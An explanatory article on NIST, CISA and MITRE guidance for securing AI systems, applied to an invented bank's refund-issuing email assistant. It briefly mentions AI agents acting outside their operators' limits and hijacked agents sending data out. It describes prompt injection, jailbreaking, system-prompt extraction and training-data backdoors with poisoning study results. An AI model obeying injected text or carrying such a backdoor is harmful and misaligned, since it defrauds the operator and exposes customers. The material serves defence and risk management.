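# NIST, CISA and MITRE guidance on securing AI systems, and how organisations put it into practice

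## Who publishes AI security guidance in the United States, and in what forms

AI security guidance consists of public documents on how to protect artificial intelligence systems against attack, theft and misuse. In the United States, most of it comes from two federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and from MITRE, a private non-profit company that does research for the government. Their publications include broad frameworks for managing risk, lists of specific safeguards, a catalogue of known attacks and warnings about current threats. Private companies can choose whether to follow most of this guidance, unless a law, regulator or contract requires them to.

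The documents overlap, many are still drafts, and some have had new names since September 2026. To use them, a security team has to know who published each one and what kind of document it is.

### The organisations

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. It was founded in 1901 and is funded by Congress. It is a "non-regulatory" agency, according to GovInfo's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Publications*, so it cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice. NIST's *Publications* catalogue sorts its security documents into numbered series, including Special Publications (SP), which contain guidelines and recommendations, and Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). Much of its work on AI security appears as Special Publications or Internal Reports (IR).

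NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) develops practical guidance with industry. Another NIST centre tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is industry's main point of contact in the government on testing and securing commercial AI, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers to examine their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

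CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and Congress funds it too. It describes itself as the nation's cyber defense agency and the national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water and banking. Unlike NIST, it can give orders, but only to civilian agencies of the executive branch. A federal information security law, FISMA, lets DHS issue "binding operational directives" to those agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020). The directives don't apply to national security systems, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*.

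A CISA directive of June 10, 2026 instructs federal agencies to install security updates in order of risk. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that it does not apply to federal contractors, although agencies must review their contracts with them. CISA's directives do not bind private companies such as banks either, but a CISA official encouraged everyone outside the agencies to treat them as best practice, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals.

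MITRE has no authority over other organisations. According to its *Our Story*, it was chartered in 1958 as a non-profit to give the US Air Force engineering advice. Today it runs six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research bodies that a private organisation operates for a government sponsor. Their sponsors include DHS and NIST (MITRE, 2025). The NIST-sponsored center works only on cybersecurity. MITRE has operated it since 2014, and MITRE (2024) announced that the contract had been renewed through 2029.

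MITRE staff help write NIST guidance. NIST's most important current draft on AI security is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). Its title page names nine authors, two from NIST and seven from MITRE. MITRE also publishes under its own name, most notably ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Advice that appears in both a NIST document and a MITRE one may therefore not represent two independent opinions.

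Companies exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are membership organisations, usually non-profit, that the owners and operators of critical infrastructure set up for their own sector. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* dates the idea to a presidential directive of May 1998, after which the government asked each sector to create one. The council now has 28 member organisations. Banks, insurers and other financial firms join FS-ISAC, which was founded in 1999 and has members operating in more than 75 countries. Member firms pay for it and elect its board. ISACs cannot regulate their members, but they can adapt general guidance to their members' business.

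### Why some documents say "SI"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in reports, policy documents and letters. As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order uses SI for the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, so the term covers even a simple fraud detector. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually has a narrower meaning, a machine that surpasses people at everything.

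MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that agencies need not revise what they issued earlier and that the wording of existing statutes stays the same. However, the order calls for draft legislation on a federal definition of super intelligence (SI), which could change the statutes later.

NIST's project page for the Cyber AI Profile now has the heading "Cyber SI Profile", but the draft available there keeps its old title. COSAiS, a project to select safeguards for AI, became COSIS on October 20, 2026. Readers can search for these documents using both the old and new terms or, better, the publication number, which for the profile is IR 8596 under either name.

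### What is different about securing AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system broadly as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Most current systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights over many examples. A large language model is trained on text and produces text in reply to the text it receives, called a prompt. An AI agent is a system that can also take actions through software tools, such as sending a message or moving money.

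In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Ordinary programs can keep commands and data apart. If a customer types "pay me $200" into the comment field of a web form, a properly written program only stores the sentence. A language model, however, receives the operator's standing instructions, the customer's message and any document the system looks up as one run of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but it may still act on a sentence that should have been treated only as content.

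Training brings another weakness, because a model's behaviour comes from its examples and an attacker may tamper with them. Data poisoning is the alteration of training data, or of reference documents that the system consults, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A programmer can usually fix a fault in ordinary code by changing the lines that cause it, but nobody can edit a model's weights in the same way to remove unwanted behaviour. Data can also shift without any attacker, and NIST warns in the AI RMF that such changes can affect a system in ways that are hard to understand.

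Test results also depend on chance, because many systems pick each word partly at random. The same prompt can produce a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next, so one clean test proves very little. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.99 to the power of 20). An attacker who sends it in 500 emails has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

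Megas and colleagues write that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and that some are difficult to remove because they are inherent in the model or its training data. But an AI system is still mostly ordinary software, with servers, passwords and network connections that attackers can target in the usual ways. The Cyber AI Profile is for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme and need to extend it.

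An invented case will serve to try out the guidance. A regional bank has an AI assistant for customer service. It reads customers' emails, searches the bank's internal documents for the relevant rules and drafts replies, and it can issue refunds of up to $200. No real bank stands behind the example. The assistant has four parts:

- a large language model, which reads the text and decides what to do next;
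- a document store, with the bank's policies, fee schedules and procedures;
- tools, which are the software functions for reading and sending email, searching the store and issuing a refund;
- accounts, the identities under which the assistant logs in to the bank's other systems, each with its own permissions.

Most of the bank's difficulties arise because anyone with an email address can send text to this model, and the model can transfer money.

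### The kinds of document, and their uses

Suppose the bank's security team worries that a stranger's email could trick the assistant into paying a refund. Each kind of document helps with a different part of the problem.

A framework lists outcomes or activities for managing a risk and leaves the method, including how to configure systems, to the organisation. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 groups its outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF has four: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Using the CSF, the team might notice that it has put all its effort into preventing wrongful refunds and none into detecting them. It could also use the CSF to explain this gap to the bank's directors in terms they can follow.

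A profile narrows a framework to one technology, sector or use and sets priorities for it, which helps a team with limited money decide what to do first. The Cyber AI Profile applies the CSF to AI, and NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images or other content. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes another profile for AI in critical infrastructure.

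The team turns to a list of controls, which are specific safeguards that one person can put in place and another can check. NIST's main list, SP 800-53, includes "least privilege", the rule that an account should have only the permissions its work requires. To apply it, the team can assign an engineer to remove every permission from the assistant's payment account except issuing small refunds. An auditor can later check whether the engineer did so.

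SP 800-53 is a very long list, however, and is meant for information systems in general. A control overlay selects and adapts controls from it for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page lists five uses that the COSIS project will cover: assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The bank's assistant would fall under both the first use and the single-agent one, since it answers questions and also acts. Once the overlays exist, they should spare the bank much of the work of selecting controls.

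MITRE's attack catalogue, ATLAS, lists attackers' aims (tactics) and methods (techniques), along with mitigations and case studies. The team can use it to work out what an attacker might try through a hostile email and to plan tests. It is a poor guide to priorities, because a technique's inclusion does not show how likely anyone is to use it against a bank.

An advisory is a notice about a particular threat or weakness, with recommended action. CISA issues many of them, often with other agencies, and the right use is to check promptly whether the bank runs the affected product and to act if it does. CISA also publishes longer practice guides. One, which it published with NIST and the National Security Agency on October 16, 2026, lists ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their operators' limits during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes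 Off-Script* notes that deployers such as the bank can also apply them. NIST already had a general guide to handling security incidents, SP 800-61.

| Document | Kind | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | Framework | 2024 | Final |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Framework | January 2023 | Final; NIST is revising it |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Profile | July 2024 | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
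| Critical infrastructure profile | Profile | April 2026 (concept note) | In preparation |
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | Control list | 2020, with later updates | Final |
| COSIS | Overlays | August 2025 (concept paper) | In preparation |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack catalogue | 2021 | In use; MITRE keeps updating it |
| SP 800-61, Revision 3 | Incident guide | 2025 | Final; NIST plans an update for AI |
| Key practices for AI agent incidents | Practice guide | October 2026 | Published |

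Most of the general documents are finished, but most of those applying them to AI security are not. In December 2026 the bank can work from a complete control list, but the overlay that would adapt the list to its assistant is still unfinished. The bank can use the drafts in the meantime, as long as someone rechecks them when NIST revises them.

### How NIST writes a document, and where companies come in

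The Cyber AI Profile is a good example of the process. NIST published a short concept paper on what the profile might contain in February 2025 and discussed it at a public workshop in April. In August and September it held three working sessions, one on each of the profile's subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It released the preliminary draft on December 16 and accepted comments until January 30, 2026. It held three more working sessions in April and May.

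NIST next publishes an initial public draft, takes another round of comments and then issues a final text. It planned to release the initial public draft in 2026, according to Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*. Yet NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which already uses the new terminology, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Other documents take longer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) reports that NIST asked for early views on a revised security handbook for executives in January 2024 and had a draft ready only in October 2026.

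Companies can take part at each of these stages. They can join a project's "community of interest", speak at working sessions and send written comments, which the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The overlay project has an open group on Slack, a workplace chat service, where members talk directly with the NIST staff in charge. Some channels are open to fewer people. For example, members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the October 2026 incident practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

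NIST's questions to commenters show which parts of its guidance they can influence. For the Cyber AI Profile, it asked how to rank the outcomes and which outside standards and guidelines to cite. A citation is valuable to whoever wrote the standard or sells services around it. NIST also asked patent holders to come forward if users of the guidance would need their patents, and it may require them to promise licences on fair terms or for free.

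NIST revises its drafts in response to comments. For example, the second draft of its profile for semiconductor manufacturing, issued in December 2026, removed the tables in the February 2025 draft that rated how critical each item was, and made clearer that the profile is voluntary (NIST, 2026). Both changes probably make the profile easier for manufacturers to accept. It is less clear whether they make it more useful to a plant's security team, since such ratings help people decide where to begin.

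Involving industry this closely makes sense because the companies that build and run AI systems know things about them that NIST does not. But the process favours firms that can spare staff for a year of workshops, which a regional bank may not be able to do. The White House also influences NIST's guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST has to do this in the revision now under way, along with any technical changes.

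## Assigning responsibility and listing AI systems

Before the bank chooses safeguards for its assistant, it has to make someone responsible for the assistant and know which other AI systems it runs. NIST's AI RMF covers both tasks. It goes well beyond security, covering accuracy and fairness among other things, and an organisation can use it to decide whether to run an AI system and on what conditions.

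### The four functions as a procedure

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a desired result, usually in one sentence. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. An organisation may pick the subcategories it wants and work through them in any order, but NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage. Users repeat the cycle as the system changes.

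NIST's Govern function applies to the whole organisation. Managers start from the laws that bind them, their existing policies and the losses their directors are willing to bear. They then decide who is responsible for what and how much risk to accept, which NIST calls risk tolerance. NIST leaves that level to organisations, telling them to follow their sector's rules or, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. This work produces written policies, a list of roles and an inventory of AI systems.

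At the bank, the head of customer service could own the assistant, since that department benefits from it and can do without it for a day if something goes wrong. The security team would set conditions, and a board committee would accept or refuse the remaining risk. NIST's *Govern*, part of the Playbook, an online companion to the framework, advises organisations to manage testing separately from development. A regional bank may have too few specialists for that, and NIST concedes that separate teams for development, risk management and audit may be impractical in smaller organisations. It mentions another approach, "effective challenge", in which experts question a design and have the standing to change it, but this only helps if they can delay the launch.

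Map deals with one system at a time. The team gathers its purpose, its expected users, the suppliers' documentation and reports of incidents involving similar systems. It writes down what the system cannot do reliably, how people will oversee it, and how likely and how serious each harm would be. It then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. The assistant's purpose is to answer routine questions and pay small refunds, but its users include anyone who sends an email, so a team that considers only honest customers will miss the main danger.

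In Measure, the team chooses a test for each risk it found in Map, starting with the most serious. NIST wants people other than the system's front-line developers to take part in the regular assessments. The team keeps the test material and results, along with a list of the risks it cannot or will not measure. The bank, for instance, probably cannot check whether someone poisoned the data its supplier used to train the model. If the team skips the list, which is easy to do, a director who sees only good test results might assume that someone has ruled this out.

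In Manage, the organisation uses the test results, its risk tolerance and its budget to decide whether to deploy the system and whether something other than AI would do the job as well. A web form with fixed rules could handle many of the bank's refunds. The organisation can mitigate each serious risk that remains, transfer it (by insurance, for example), avoid it or accept it. NIST's *Manage*, another part of the Playbook, recommends a written record of the risks that the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely reduced. The plan should also name who can switch the system off.

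The Playbook describes a common way to rank risks, which is to multiply the impact of an event by its likelihood. Suppose that fraudsters send the bank 500 hostile emails a month and that 1% of them succeed, each winning a $200 refund. The expected loss is $1,000 a month (500 × 0.01 × $200), which the bank might well accept. But an attacker who finds a wording that works half the time can send it 10,000 times, and the expected loss is then $1 million. The $200 limit doesn't restrict the number of refunds, so an estimate based on last month's average could be too low by a factor of a thousand.

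### How the Playbook turns results into actions

The Playbook has an entry for each subcategory, with an explanation, suggested actions, further reading and questions for the organisation to answer in writing. Govern 1.6 states only that the organisation has mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources in line with its priorities. The suggested actions are more specific: naming the person or team who maintains the inventory, and deciding which systems belong in it and what to record about each. The bank could turn these into a rule that its operational risk manager keeps the list, checks it every quarter and lets no new system go live without an entry.

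The bank has to take that last step itself. Many actions under Govern begin with "Establish policies", so a team can follow them faithfully and produce only documents. NIST calls the Playbook "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and says readers can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

The Playbook is also old. NIST planned to update it about twice a year, but the latest entry in the *Playbook Audit Log* is from August 2023, before agents like the bank's assistant were common. NIST now says it will update the Playbook once it has revised the framework.

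### Filling in an inventory entry

An AI inventory is an organised record of the AI systems an organisation uses. According to the Playbook, it should allow quick answers to questions about a single model, such as when it was last updated, and about all models, such as how many are in use. NIST prefers a complete inventory but accepts one limited to high-risk systems as a minimum.

NIST's examples of what to record include documentation, links to source code, incident response plans and the names of people to contact, but not the tools a system can use or the permissions of its accounts. These may be the most important details to record for an agent, so the bank's entry below has a field for each.

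| Field | What to record | Entry for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person who answers for the system and can switch it off | Head of customer service; the duty manager out of hours |
| Model and version | The exact version and when it last changed | Commercial large language model, fixed version, in use since October 5, 2026 |
| Data | What the system reads and keeps | Customer emails, including names and account details; bank policies, fee schedules and procedures |
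| Tools | Every action the system can take | Read email, send email, search the document store, issue a refund |
| Permissions | What each account may do, and what enforces the limits | Customer service mailbox: read and send. Document store: read only. Payments: refunds of up to $200 each. To confirm: does the payment system enforce the limit? |
| Supplier | Who provides each part | Model: an outside AI company. Document store and tools: the bank's own IT department |
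| Harm if it fails | The worst plausible results | Many wrongful refunds; one customer's details sent to another; wrong advice about fees |

The most useful entry in the table is the unanswered question under permissions, which is whether the payment system itself rejects refunds above $200. If it does, an attacker who controls the model still cannot get more than $200 in one payment, whereas a prompt injection may cause the model to ignore a limit that exists only in the assistant's instructions. Customers and staff would see no difference until an attack, but the bank can find out by asking the engineer who runs the payment system.

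The exact version matters because a supplier may change a model without changing its name, and the bank's earlier test results may then no longer apply. The entry also shows dangers that come from combining tools. For example, an assistant that can read account details and send email could send those details to a stranger, even if the bank lowered the refund limit.

### Why inventories and risk registers fail

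An inventory lists only what people report, and staff often start using AI without asking anyone. When a loan officer pastes a customer's file into a free chatbot to get a summary, there is no purchase or new project to trigger an approval process. A ban may only lead the officer to hide it, so offering an approved tool that does the same job is more useful. The Playbook's advice on outside components, reproduced on the security controls catalogue myctrl.tools, includes lists of approved software and standard forms for documenting models. The bank can also find some undeclared tools by comparing its inventory with expense claims and network logs.

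Other systems arrive through products the bank already has. *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, published by the legal news service Mondaq, notes that third-party tools increasingly incorporate AI and that many organisations lack dedicated resources to manage the risks. Suppose the bank bought its customer records software in 2019 and the supplier now switches on a feature that summarises incoming letters. The feature reads text written by strangers, so it is open to prompt injection, but the bank's security review is seven years old. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of new AI features and leave them off until the bank agrees. The Playbook suggests treating a supplier's refusal to answer questions about its system as a sign of higher risk.

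A risk register, which lists known risks with a rating for each, can fail even when it is accurate. For example, a security team might enter "prompt injection: high" and find the entry still there a year later, because only customer service has the money to fix it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST released in October 2026, recommends feeding technology risk registers into the overall picture of risk that senior leaders use. The draft also covers AI. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that organisations should describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks.

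For the bank, this means replacing "prompt injection: high" with an estimate of how much money an attacker could take in one night before anyone noticed, which directors are more likely to act on. The entry still needs a named person, a deadline and a decision, and no framework can make managers supply them. NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF alone will not create the accountability or incentives that risk management needs.

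### Is the framework too general for security work?

Security is only a small part of the AI RMF. NIST lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven traits of trustworthy AI, and the other six concern reliability, safety, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. A secure system keeps its data confidential, prevents unauthorised changes and stays available, while a resilient one can withstand unexpected events or recover from them. NIST names data poisoning, the theft of models or training data, and adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) as common security concerns, but does not include prompt injection. It published the framework in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and refers readers to the CSF and other guidelines for security measures.

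Measure 2.7 is the only one of the 72 subcategories that mentions security. Its desired result is that the organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the findings. The Playbook's actions for it, also reproduced on myctrl.tools, include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and using measures such as the time an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and passing scores to human judgment.

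Critics of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) can argue that it neither directs security work nor lets anyone measure it. One bank might send its assistant 20 hostile emails and file the result, while another attacks its own for three months, and both could say they had achieved Measure 2.7. A customer or auditor who hears that a company "follows the AI RMF" learns very little about how well it would resist an attack. NIST concedes part of this by listing the lack of agreed, reliable ways to measure AI risk among the challenges users face.

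The number of security concerns the framework leaves out is harder to establish. Only one of the 72 subcategories names security, but several others help with it, including those on monitoring, suppliers and shutting down a system that misbehaves. CLS Labs, a small security company, told NIST in its *NIST AI RMF Playbook Contribution* (2026) that it had found three gaps in the Playbook. It reported sending more than 1.5 million hostile inputs to over 273 language models, with models from several vendors judging the results. It concluded that standard safety tests understate the danger once a model has tools or looks up documents, which is relevant to the bank's assistant. But the company tested models and did not compare the Playbook with a full list of known attacks, so the three additions it chose to propose don't show how much is missing.

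NIST responds to criticism that the framework is too general by saying that it was written for every sector and use, and that users should adapt it. Many companies prefer a general framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They praised its common language and its voluntary, non-prescriptive approach. Their members have invested heavily in using the framework and would have to comply with anything stricter, so their support is better evidence that it is convenient than that it makes systems secure.

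NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) adapts the framework to generative AI in any sector. It describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions under each of the four functions. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 12 such risks. The most obvious security risk is information security, which the profile discusses in terms that include prompt injection, data poisoning and the help a model can give to hackers. Two more overlap with security: data privacy, because an attacker may extract personal details, and the "value chain", meaning the models, data and software that come from suppliers. Most of the rest, such as false statements, harmful bias and environmental damage, can arise without an attacker.

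The planned profile for critical infrastructure would be stricter about how systems behave when something goes wrong. Sheh and Stanley propose to address operators' need for predictable behaviour, systems that fail safely, and resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. They also want to help operators state requirements that developers and suppliers can act on. Their examples include security agents with tested limits, plant monitoring systems hardened against hostile input, and robots with backup safety systems. Most of these examples come from physical operations rather than banking, and the demand for "deterministic behavior" is hard to apply to a language model that picks its words partly at random. The two-page proposal does not yet contain any actions that a bank could follow.

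NIST's general guidance is enough for naming an owner, listing systems and deciding what risk to accept, because these tasks are much the same in a bank as in a hospital. To decide how to stop a hostile email, a bank needs more specific documents, such as the Cyber AI Profile and the financial sector's own version of the AI RMF.

### The revision since July 2025

NIST has not yet published a revised AI RMF, more than 16 months after the AI Action Plan asked for one. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* website states that version 1.0 "is being revised". NIST updated its AI programme's website on September 30, 2026 to adopt the term "super intelligence", but announced no new version there. Version 1.0, with its original wording, therefore remains the one to use.

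Govern 3 is likely to change, because its subject is diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST has to remove references to these. The category also contains Govern 3.2, which covers who oversees an AI system and what their duties are. The bank needs this subcategory for its assistant. If NIST deletes the whole category, it will have to move Govern 3.2 elsewhere or lose it. The removals the plan asked for do not affect Measure 2.7.

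Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Subcategory numbers may change in either case, so the bank should write the version next to any subcategory number it cites in its policies and contracts, especially as some state laws refer to the framework.

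## Classifying the possible attacks

Now that the bank's security team has the assistant and its capabilities in its inventory, it needs to know how attackers could target the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST publishes as AI 100-2, sorts the known attacks on AI models into classes and describes the defences against each. Its six authors came from NIST, the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, Northeastern University and the technology company Cisco. This is the second edition and still the current one. The material on generative AI changed most from the first edition of January 2024, with more on suppliers and a new section on agents, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*.

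The classification covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data and respond to input. It excludes ordinary break-ins, such as stealing the password to the assistant's payment account, and mistakes a model makes when no one is attacking it.

### Five questions about an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by asking five questions:

- What type of system is it? Predictive AI sorts or forecasts, as a credit-scoring model does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content.
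- At what stage does the attack happen? An attacker can interfere while developers train the model, or wait until it is in use.
- What is the attacker's goal? It may be to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong results (an "integrity" violation) or to obtain private information. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.
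- What can the attacker reach? Some attacks require control of the training data or the model itself, and others only the ability to send it questions. A further possibility with generative AI is control of a web page or document that the model will read.
- How much does the attacker know? In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can only try inputs and watch the results.

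The bank can start with a broad distinction between agents and systems that only generate content, which NIST makes in *COSAiS Use Cases*, written for the planned control overlays. Vassilev and colleagues treat agents as generative systems with tools attached and cover them in two paragraphs. The same attacks work on both, but a hijacked agent can also take actions such as running harmful code or sending data out.

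### The main classes

Evasion is an attack on a predictive model in use. The attacker alters an input, often in a way that people barely notice, so that the model misjudges it. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a vision system misread them. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 that someone had disguised, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. At the bank, the fraud detector is more exposed to evasion than the assistant.

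Poisoning happens during training. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt the data its spam filter learned from, so that later malicious emails would get through. Some poisoning damages a model's answers generally, which its owners will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

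In a privacy attack, someone uses a model's answers to learn about its training data or its design. For example, if a model was built from a study of people with a rare disease, an attacker might work out that a person's record was in the training data and therefore that the person has the disease. A language model can also reveal text it is given during use, including its operator's instructions. Researchers recovered more than 60% of these instructions from certain models with a few fixed requests.

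A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component that somebody else made. An attacker might publish a free model with a hidden backdoor and wait for companies to build products on it. The backdoor can survive even if a company trains the model further on its own data.

Direct prompting attacks come from the system's own user. A familiar example is jailbreaking, in which a user gets a chatbot to give answers its developer has forbidden, perhaps by asking it to play a character with no rules.

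In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into something the model will read, and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe a hostile email that makes an email assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book, so the attack spreads by itself.

### Where the bank's assistant is exposed

A hostile email from a customer to the bank's assistant could be either a direct or an indirect prompting attack. It is direct if customers count as the assistant's users, and indirect if the users are the bank's staff, whose mail the assistant handles. Many of the defences are the same, so the choice matters little for protection, but the team should choose once and keep to it so that its incident records are comparable. The table below treats customers as the users. The numbers are NIST's identifiers, which the team can copy into its risk register.

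| What could happen | Class | What the attacker needs | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email talks the assistant into an undeserved refund | Direct prompting (NISTAML.018) | An email address | Integrity |
| An honest customer forwards a message that contains hidden instructions | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | A message that a customer will pass on | Integrity |
| An email makes the assistant send out another customer's details | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | An email address | Privacy |
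| A false fee schedule gets into the document store | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | A way to add or change a document | Integrity |
| The supplier's model contains a backdoor | Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Control over the model before the bank gets it | Any of them |
| Emails set the assistant long, pointless tasks | Direct prompting (NISTAML.018) | An email address | Availability |

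NIST lists the technique behind the false fee schedule under indirect prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because the attacker changes what the model reads without altering its training. In June 2025 NIST found an error on one page of the index of identifiers by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST plans to correct the error in a future revision, so the team should record which edition it used.

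### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. If this were true, it would protect large models, because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

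Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

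The bank has more to fear from a model that moves money than from one that produces gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complicated backdoor, such as one that steals data, in a leading model, which would also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack closer to the one the bank fears. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for three small models, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that operates a computer. In one test, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file location in the user's request. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the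 smallest, with 600 million parameters. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a buyer who tested only for quality would not have detected the poisoning.

In this attack, the training data contained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents.

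Larger models may not always be easier to poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which posts in public discussions nudged models towards preferring one thing over another. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Both findings can be true, because this training may weaken a slight preference that affects many answers but not a rule tied to a rare trigger.

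The bank cannot inspect its supplier's training data, but it controls its own document store, where an attacker would need to plant much less material. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. The bank should therefore find out who can add documents to the store and whether anyone checks what they add.

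### Why no defence comes with a guarantee

Engineers can prove that some encryption methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and these often fail under serious attack. One research team defeated 13 published defences against evasion, and another defeated 10 methods of detecting altered inputs. One reason is that inventors often test their defences only against existing attacks. Researchers also use different assumptions and tests, so their results are hard to compare.

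Three defences against evasion have held up better than others. Developers can train a model on altered inputs labelled with the correct answers, average its predictions over many slightly changed copies of an input, or prove that small changes to an input will not alter its answer. All three take extra computing power, and the first two usually make the model less accurate on normal inputs. The proofs are also hard to extend to large models.

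Vassilev and colleagues see no single best balance between accuracy and resistance to attack. They reject only options that are worse than some alternative on one count and no better on any other, and leave the choice among the rest to each organisation. The bank would face a similar choice in filtering its incoming mail. If it receives 20,000 honest emails a month and a strict filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 200 customers get no reply. A looser filter would block fewer honest emails but let more attacks in.

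NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* report concludes that current defences against prompt injection do not fully protect against every technique. It suggests designing systems to assume that a model exposed to hostile text will sometimes obey it. This gives the bank another reason to have the payment system enforce the refund limit.

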